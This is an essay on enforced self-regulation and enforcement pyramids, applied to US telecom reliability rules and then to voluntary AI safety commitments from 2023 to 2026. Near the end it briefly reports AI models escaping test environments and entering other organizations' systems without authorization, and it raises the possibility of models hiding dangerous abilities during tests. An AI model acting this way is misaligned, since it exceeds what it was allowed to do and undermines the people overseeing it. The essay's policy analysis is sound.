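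Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, argued that companies are often better than the state at finding their own violations. One American drug company sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week, while the Australian government sent one inspector a year, for a day, with advance notice. Company inspectors could also set traps that government inspectors had no legal authority to set. For example, one quality manager slipped weak samples into a laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. But managers can overrule their own inspectors when a remedy costs too much, and Braithwaite considered this the basic weakness of voluntary self-regulation.

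### Who writes, approves and punishes

Braithwaite's remedy, enforced self-regulation, has five parts:

1. **Writing.** The state makes each company write rules suited to its own operations.
2. **Approval.** An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. They have to meet minimum standards set by the legislature, and citizens' groups can comment on them.
3. **Checking.** The company sets up an independent compliance unit, which government inspectors audit. They inspect a company directly only if it is too small to have a unit.
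4. **Reporting.** If managers overrule the unit, its director has to tell the agency. Failing to do so is a crime.
5. **Punishment.** The state can punish a company for breaking its own approved rules.

Several other arrangements also give companies a part in writing the rules:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | What the state can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry or each company | Nobody outside the industry | Nothing |
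| Coregulation | Usually an industry association, for all its members | The state oversees or approves them | Depends on the scheme |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each company | The state | Breaking the company's own rules |
| Plan-only rule | Each company | Nobody | Having no plan or, under some rules, not carrying it out |
| Ordinary regulation | The state | The state | Breaking the state's rules |

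The cybersecurity rule the FCC proposed in January 2025 was partly a plan-only rule. Such a rule does not stop a company from writing an undemanding plan. Under enforced self-regulation, the agency could reject such a plan.

Approving a separate rulebook for each of several thousand carriers would be a huge task. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) suggested that the state could write a default rule and let companies propose their own only if they wanted something different. The FCC's 911 certification rule is close to this, since a company can follow the FCC's list or defend an alternative.

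### Two pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged regulatory responses in two pyramids, which are widest at the bottom because a regulator should use the lowest steps most often. The first applies to a single company and rises from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, license suspension and license revocation. The second applies to an industry and rises from self-regulation to enforced self-regulation, then to state rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to state rules with automatic punishment.

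A regulator should climb these ladders using a strategy called tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates with a company until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once the company complies again. The strategy comes from studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating.

In the pyramid, regulators try persuasion first because it costs little and because many managers want to do the right thing. During fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite saw owners agree to expensive improvements even where the state never prosecuted anyone. Treating well-meaning managers as cheats can make them resist.

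But persuasion alone would let cheats profit. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles's estimate, based on his experience in the US price control office during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply too, but only if the threat to punish the cheats was credible. These figures are an official's impression, but they explain why the penalties at the top of the pyramid matter even to companies that will never face them. An honest company is more willing to spend money on safety if competitors that don't are likely to be punished.

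The threat has to be one the regulator would carry out. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Viewers and politicians would object to that in all but extreme cases, so the station can ignore lesser demands. An agency with several milder penalties can match the penalty to the offense.

### The company's choice

For a company that cares only about money, the choice comes down to an inequality. It adopts a practice if

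*b* + *dP* ≥ *c*,

where *b* is the practice's benefit to the company, *d* is the chance that the regulator catches the company if it skips the practice, *P* is the penalty and *c* is the cost.

Suppose a practice costs a company $10 million and saves it $4 million in outages, for a net cost of $6 million. If the chance of detecting a company that doesn't adopt the practice is 20 percent, the penalty has to be at least $6 million ÷ 0.2 = $30 million to make adoption worthwhile.

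The FCC's settlements over 911 outages have been smaller than that. The last column shows the minimum chance of detection at which a penalty of each size would make this practice worth adopting.

| Company and year of settlement | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink, 2015 | $16 million | 38% |
| T-Mobile, 2015 | $17.5 million | 34% |
| AT&T, 2018 | $5.25 million | Too small even at 100% |
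| T-Mobile, 2021 | $19.5 million | 31% |
| AT&T, 2024 | $950,000 | Too small even at 100% |

These settlements could still be large enough to deter carriers from skipping cheaper practices. If the practice cost $5 million instead of $10 million, a $5 million penalty would be enough. But the FCC reached these settlements after outages, while investigating possible breaches of its rules. A carrier that skips a best practice and has no outage pays nothing, and even after an outage, skipping the practice is not in itself an offense. The Supreme Court also confirmed in 2026 that companies can refuse to pay an FCC fine until the government sues and wins, which lowers the expected penalty further.

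Raising the chance of detection is often easier than raising the penalty. If a yearly outside audit raised that chance from 20 to 50 percent, the penalty needed would fall from $30 million to $12 million.

The inequality also shows why a drastic penalty can be a weak deterrent. Suppose losing its license would cost the company $1 billion, but the regulator would revoke it in only one of every thousand cases it detected. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.001 × $1 billion, or $200,000. If the regulator instead imposed a $40 million fine in 80 percent of the cases it detected, the expected penalty would be $6.4 million, which is enough.

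Stricter rules can backfire for a related reason. Braithwaite cites the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a standard raises the cost of complying while the expected penalty stays about the same. Companies that still comply do better, but others give up and risk the penalty, and beyond some point the industry's overall performance gets worse. That point differs between companies, which is an argument for letting the agency approve different rules for each.

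### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When two business school researchers studied the results, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

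King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

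Firms that joined were already dirtier than others, and they did not clean up any faster. In some comparisons, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms, but that method could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, so the association could have pointed to a large improvement among its members. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the program had probably not caused it. Rauscher's case for the telecom best practices lacked such a comparison.

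The study did not measure accidents, which some of the codes were meant to prevent, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did. But the result fits general problems of self-regulation that Lenox (2004) identified in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*: bad performers may join to improve their image, members may do less than they promised, and outsiders share the benefits without contributing. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had also found collective action problems in Responsible Care.

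By the time of the study, the association was moving toward third-party checks. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article published by Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, concludes that effective programs rely on clear and impartial evaluation, and on pressure from outside groups or a threat of government regulation.

No outsider could repeat this study for American telecom. King and Lenox had public data that each factory had to report, and a list of the program's members. The FCC has kept outage reports confidential since 2004, and nobody publishes a list of which carriers follow which practices.

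### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the industry changed, and the publisher's summary calls the success of the industry's self-regulation "surprising".

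Besides writing advice, INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant on site, with experts from other utilities taking part, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO decides what they are. It reports its findings directly to chief executives. Chief executives also sat on the telecom councils, but the councils never inspected a carrier's network.

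GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. But a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backed it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC an assessment it had made of a member. The NRC could then inspect the member itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. This arrangement resembles the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, with persuasion at the bottom and a credible penalty at the top.

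The evidence that INPO had an effect is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and government regulation was in place throughout. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, attribute part of the industry's success to INPO's monitoring and incentives and part to other causes.

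INPO also worked under conditions that telecom lacks. It had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and an accident at one utility could threaten them all. A US commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill wrote that an industry's reputation can depend on "its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Telecom has thousands of carriers, and they have less reason to police one another because a carrier may gain customers when a rival has an outage.

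Even INPO's position is not secure. Several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the startups stay out, the NRC may have to do more of this reviewing itself.

### Where American telecom stands

The FCC has used the lower three steps of the industry pyramid, but unevenly:

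| Step | What the FCC has used for reliability and security | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Best practices and cybersecurity assurances | No regular figures on which companies follow them |
| Enforced self-regulation | 911 certification, in part | Nothing similar for software testing or signaling |
| State rules with discretionary punishment | Outage reports and cooperation in disasters | No general rule on backup power at cell sites |
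| State rules with automatic punishment | None of the rules discussed so far | The FCC decides case by case whether to pursue a fine |

The gaps make tit-for-tat hard to use. A regulator has to notice when a company stops cooperating, but the FCC usually learns that a carrier has skipped a practice only after a large outage. The regulator then needs a response it can direct at that company. AT&T broke no rule when it neglected six recommended practices before its 2024 outage, and the FCC could have made them binding only by writing a rule for the whole industry. Even the FCC's quick rulemaking on wireless outage reports in 2004 took six months, and a new rule generally applies only to future conduct.

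The pyramid for single companies has similar gaps. The FCC often issues reminders and sometimes reaches settlements, and an officer who signs a false 911 certification risks prosecution for perjury. At the top, the FCC could revoke a wireless carrier's licenses, but revoking AT&T's or Verizon's would cut off tens of millions of customers, so carriers have good reason to doubt that it would do so over a skipped software test.

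An agency can bluff for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study of British water pollution inspectors who exaggerated the consequences of prosecution, although the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last in the United States, where companies are quicker to go to court. The FCC's 1992 threat to mandate mutual aid looks like a similar bluff, and the wireless industry did go to court when the FCC imposed its backup-power rule in 2007.

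### Binding codes that the industry writes

The American electricity industry kept drafting its own reliability standards after they became enforceable. Power companies had relied on voluntary standards since the 1960s. On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from both countries found that companies had violated the standards and recommended making them compulsory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

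Under that law, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards with the industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to write one on a particular subject but can't write the text itself. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and can fine them, subject to the commission's review. The law set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. The first standards became binding in 2007.

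This is coregulation, since the same standards apply across the industry. It gives the regulator a step the FCC lacks. The FCC can ask CSRIC for advice, but CSRIC has no duty to produce enforceable text. NERC's standards must be clear enough for auditors to apply.

Leaving the drafting to the industry can also cause delay. After cold weather shut down power plants in Texas in 2011, investigators recommended better preparation for winter. NERC relied on voluntary guidance instead of a binding standard until a disaster in February 2021, when plants froze again and millions of Texans lost power. Telecom had also left known advice voluntary until a disaster.

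Australia applies coregulation to telecom itself. Under a 1997 law, industry bodies write codes and the communications regulator can register them. If a code fails, the regulator can impose its own standard. For most of the scheme's history, a company that broke a registered code faced no immediate fine. The regulator first had to direct it to comply, and could seek a penalty only if the company disobeyed. In the inequality, the penalty for a first breach was zero, so a better chance of detection did not raise the expected penalty. Legislation that the government introduced in 2025 was meant to let the regulator seek penalties for a breach directly, and to raise the maximum from A$250,000 to about A$10 million.

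### Criticisms of the pyramid

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years, but the original evidence for it was thin. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on a study of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. They called these agencies "benign big guns", but acknowledged that the data could not show whether such agencies achieved more than others. John Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists later studies that he regards as evidence that the approach works.

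Critics object that regulators can't always escalate, because they may lack the money, legal power or political support, or may not know whom to punish. A theory of how to respond to violations is also little help to a regulator that can't find them. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a government department that used its staff so inflexibly that it had trouble adjusting its inspections.

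Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding more steps, so that the regulator can always afford to use one, and making companies pay part of the cost of their own punishment. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil to pay for an independent lawyer's public report on its misconduct. The FCC could similarly ask a carrier to pay for a published outside audit as part of a settlement. This works only if the regulator already has some power over the company, so it does not help with a best practice that no rule backs.

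A regulator and a company that cooperate for years may also grow too close. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged this danger and proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to take enforcement action themselves. Later writers often dropped this proposal. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that scholars largely reduced the theory to the pyramid and neglected the broader questions about regulating capitalist economies. The FCC's arrangement also omits this role for public interest groups, since CSRIC has no general consumer group.

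*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* challenges the claim that a tougher threat at the top always encourages cooperation at the bottom. It cites research showing that nonviolent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. This is evidence against the claim as a general theory of social life, but it has little relevance to fining a telephone company.

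The most serious objection for safety regulation is that some risks are too grave for a regulator to begin with persuasion. Tit-for-tat lets a company cheat once before the regulator responds, which is tolerable if the result is a late report, but not if it is a reactor accident or a city without 911. A regulator can partly answer this objection by starting at different heights on Ayres and Braithwaite's two pyramids. It can require a precaution from the beginning, and proof of it before a company operates, while its inspectors still talk to a company before fining it for a small lapse. Nuclear regulation works roughly this way, since a plant needs a license before it can run. But self-regulation then no longer comes first, and the regulator has to recognize the gravest risks before the first disaster.

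## 2023 to 2026: voluntary AI safety commitments compared

American policy on advanced AI relies mostly on self-regulation, the lowest step of the industry pyramid. Since 2023, AI companies have made three main sets of safety commitments to governments, covering frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The European Union, California and New York have since attached legal duties to some of the same practices. In June 2026, the US government suspended a model that its developer had already released.

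### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system cause harm, with both staff and outsiders taking part;
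2. share information about dangers with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do and how safe they are;
7. study the risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

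The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could meet every commitment without changing its existing products. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13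 percent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies got zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that got one may still have good security. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no sound or image models got full marks. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared nonpublic information with the government.

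The scores don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, they would have needed data on companies that never signed, like the data King and Lenox had for the chemical industry. The White House had not created a way to monitor the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommended that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done.

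### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained a more specific promise. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In its framework, each company sets thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable and explains what it will do if a model reaches one. It also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risk back below the threshold.

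Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, just as they can check whether a network has registered its internet routes. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Low scores are to be expected when a new field is compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use at any of the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without waiting for new research.

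Companies have also revised their frameworks, often without saying exactly what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated one. Including the 173 new commitments that companies added lowers the share to 48 percent. Companies publicly explained eight of the revisions, but for 64 percent of the material changes in those revisions, the explanation did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction. The figure was 30 percent under a looser standard that required only a mention of the general type of commitment. Companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70 percent) than a strengthening (52 percent).

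Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the weakening may be sensible, if a company found that a promised test didn't work, but outsiders can't judge that unless they know the promise has changed. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing the changes in five of its revisions, but not in its largest, which made 86 material changes.

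The central promise was to pause if models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to do so unilaterally. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. A company that pauses alone bears the cost and may lose its place to a less careful rival. Voluntary outage reporting in telecom failed because of the same problem, as each company did best if only the others reported.

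The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so the grades are partly a matter of judgment. The institute also could not verify what companies told it. The retreat on pausing is firmer evidence because it appears in the companies' own documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

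### The White House accord of 2026

In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI models had broken out of their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

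The accord describes four layers of protection, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also keeps them from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
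3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. **The board.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed to:

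| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

In January it will be easy to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but harder to learn what the auditor found. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company will also follow its own internal standards, and the auditor reports to the company's board. None of the four layers includes publishing the results or giving them to the government. AT&T and Verizon commissioned outside assessments after Salt Typhoon and then refused to give them to a senator, and an AI company could do the same without breaking the accord.

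The wording on the board meeting is weaker still, since the companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The accord still asks for more independent checking than the telecom councils did. In 34 years, no council has asked carriers in general to hire outside auditors and have them report to the board.

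### Commitments that have become law

Three jurisdictions have turned parts of the voluntary system into legal duties.

**The European Union.** Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, at least until formal European standards are ready in August 2027 or later. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed the code, xAI had signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined.

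California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents sooner than California requires. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed it among state laws in force or due to take effect.

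California's law is the stricter kind of plan-only rule, because the state can punish a company that doesn't carry out its plan. The European system is closer to enforced self-regulation, because a company's framework has to meet outside criteria and the company has to send it to a regulator.

If a state fines companies for breaking their own promises, those companies have a reason to promise less. Zhu's figures don't show this happening yet. In revisions completed before California's law took effect, 78 percent of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72 percent in revisions completed afterward, but there were only a few revisions in each period. The law also requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, but not a list of the changes. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of their changes before the law took effect and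 67 percent afterward.

All three jurisdictions also want to hear about serious incidents:

| Source of the duty | Time to report | If people are in imminent danger |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Covered by the same range |
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours |
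| New York | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours |

The two states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's deception of its developer counts if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that broke into another company's network during a security test would often fall outside this definition. The FCC's outage rule has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover phone tracking through SS7.

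### Testing before release

The US government also has a nominally voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models, PPC Land reported, 17 months after revoking President Biden's order on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order, according to Fortune (2026).

The government soon went further, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model on national security grounds days after its release that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. Restrictions on a new OpenAI model followed. Lawfare, a legal publication, analyzed these events in October in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but companies now have good reason to think releasing a model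 without the government's agreement is risky.

### Five features compared

Stelling and colleagues compared AI frameworks with aviation, nuclear power and finance, where regulators have long enforced detailed rules. American telecom is a closer match in one respect, because for more than 30 years it has relied mainly on advice that companies may ignore.

| Feature | Telecom best practices | AI commitments |
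|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Councils of experts, mostly from the industry, by consensus | Governments and companies agree on broad pledges, and each company writes its own framework |
| Wording | One action per entry, often softened by "consider" or "where feasible" | Broad goals, and thresholds that are often hard to measure |
| Reports of failures | Compulsory for large outages since 1992 | Compulsory for a narrow set of incidents in some places |
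| Measurement of adoption | Pooled surveys that did not name companies | Outside researchers score named companies, mainly on their documents |
| Threat of a rule | Real but rare, and usually after a disaster | Weak for federal safety rules; state and EU laws already exist |

A telecom carrier could ignore a best practice but needed the agreement of the other council members to change it, whereas an AI company can revise its own safety framework at any time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this arrangement self-referential because the companies define safety, decide whether they have achieved it and change their commitments alone. Under the 2026 accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which would make the system more like the telecom councils, though those councils also had members from government and, later, public safety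 agencies.

**Wording.** Many frameworks use the phrases "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps such as a pause in development. The same phrases made it hard to say whether AT&T had followed best practices before its 2024 outage. Some thresholds have also become less precise. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later replaced the number and dates with "historical rates", although its announcement described its thresholds as sharper. Carriers' duty to protect 911 circuits similarly lost its force when the seventh council added the word "consider".

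**Reports of failures.** AI companies have disclosed embarrassing incidents that they had no clear legal duty to report, which is more than most companies did in the FCC's voluntary reporting trial. But nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they have not disclosed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to share information with one another about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that they had done so successfully, but it did not say which companies had shared what. In 2004 the FCC rejected similar claims about voluntary outage reports because it could not check them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident.

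**Measurement of adoption.** AI is ahead of telecom in measuring adoption. Within three years of the first pledges, researchers had published scores for each company, with supporting evidence. Telecom has nothing comparable for its best practices after more than 30 years. But the AI scores mostly measure what companies have written, so they would overrate a company whose staff ignored a fine framework and underrate one with excellent engineers but a modest framework. The accord's auditors could fill this gap if companies published the audit findings. The FCC's 911 certification went further than the AI scores because it covered what companies had actually done.

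The companies that signed the accord accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". But Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and one of its purposes is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). A company therefore has little reason to expect that breaking the accord would lead to a federal safety rule, whereas the FCC's chairman did threaten a rule in 1992.

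According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could in principle pursue a company that falsely claimed to have kept its pledges, though not one that openly dropped them.

State law is a more definite threat, but the penalties are small. By the earlier inequality for telecom penalties, even if California caught every violation, a $1 million fine would deter a company only from skipping precautions with a net cost below $1 million. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Publicity about a violation would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

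The suspension of Fable 5 was a far heavier penalty, and it showed that the government was willing to impose one. However, the government based it on national security, not on a broken safety commitment. Companies have learned that a dangerous model can lead to a suspension, but not which precautions would prevent one. In the regulatory pyramid, the federal government has persuasion at the bottom and a drastic measure near the top, with very little in between.

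### Differences between telecom and AI

In telecom, a council accepted a best practice only after it had worked in actual use. Many AI precautions have no such record. For the risk that people lose control of a model, Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe open research rather than finished safeguards. The lack of a record is a good argument against writing today's technical methods into law. It is also a reason to expect less from voluntary adoption, since a company can carry out an unproven precaution faithfully and still be unsafe.

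The argument is much weaker for management practices. Independent audits, prompt accident reporting and an executive responsible for risk are familiar from other industries. Yet the median AI company scored zero for having such an executive, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Governance also had the widest gap between the typical company and the best practice of its peers, with a median score of 20 percent against a possible 75. Lawmakers could require these measures without waiting for progress in AI research.

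Outages are also easier to count than AI failures. In the 1990s carriers reported at least 28 large outages every quarter, so engineers could look for trends and write practices in response. The AI failures that worry governments most are rare, and some may go undetected. If a catastrophe has the same probability *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 63 percent, so the lack of one since 2023 is almost no evidence that the pledges work. A model might also hide a dangerous ability during a test, and its developer would then be unaware of it, as a carrier is unaware of an attack its firewall doesn't recognize.

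This difference strengthens the case for mandatory near-miss reporting and outside testing. It also makes telecom's usual practice of writing rules after disasters a poor model for AI. After the 2012 storm left people without 911, sometimes for hours, the FCC could write a rule to prevent a repeat. But some harms that AI frameworks address, such as those from a biological weapon made with AI, could be irreversible.

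In 1990 the FCC already had authority over telephone companies, which Congress had given it decades earlier, so it could make outage reports compulsory within months. No American agency has a comparable general power over AI developers. Voluntary commitments are therefore more useful for AI than they were for telephone networks, because for many precautions the alternative in the short run is no commitment or rule at all. But AI companies also have less reason to fear that breaking their commitments will quickly lead to a federal rule.

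AI has far fewer companies to supervise than telecom, which has thousands of carriers. Only 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, so a small team of specialists could read every framework and send back those that were too weak. This makes enforced self-regulation practical for frontier AI, though it would have been impractical across all of telecom.

AI also changes much faster than telecom. The pledges of July 2023 named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as the frontier, and a rule with tests designed for those models would soon have been useless. The telecom councils took seven years to revise their cybersecurity practices, which would be far too slow for AI. This is a reason to leave technical details to companies, which can revise a framework in a day. But they can weaken it just as quickly, and Zhu found that most of their changes to existing commitments weakened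 them. Requiring companies to list every change, with the old wording beside the new, would leave them free to adapt, and the requirement would not go out of date with the next model.
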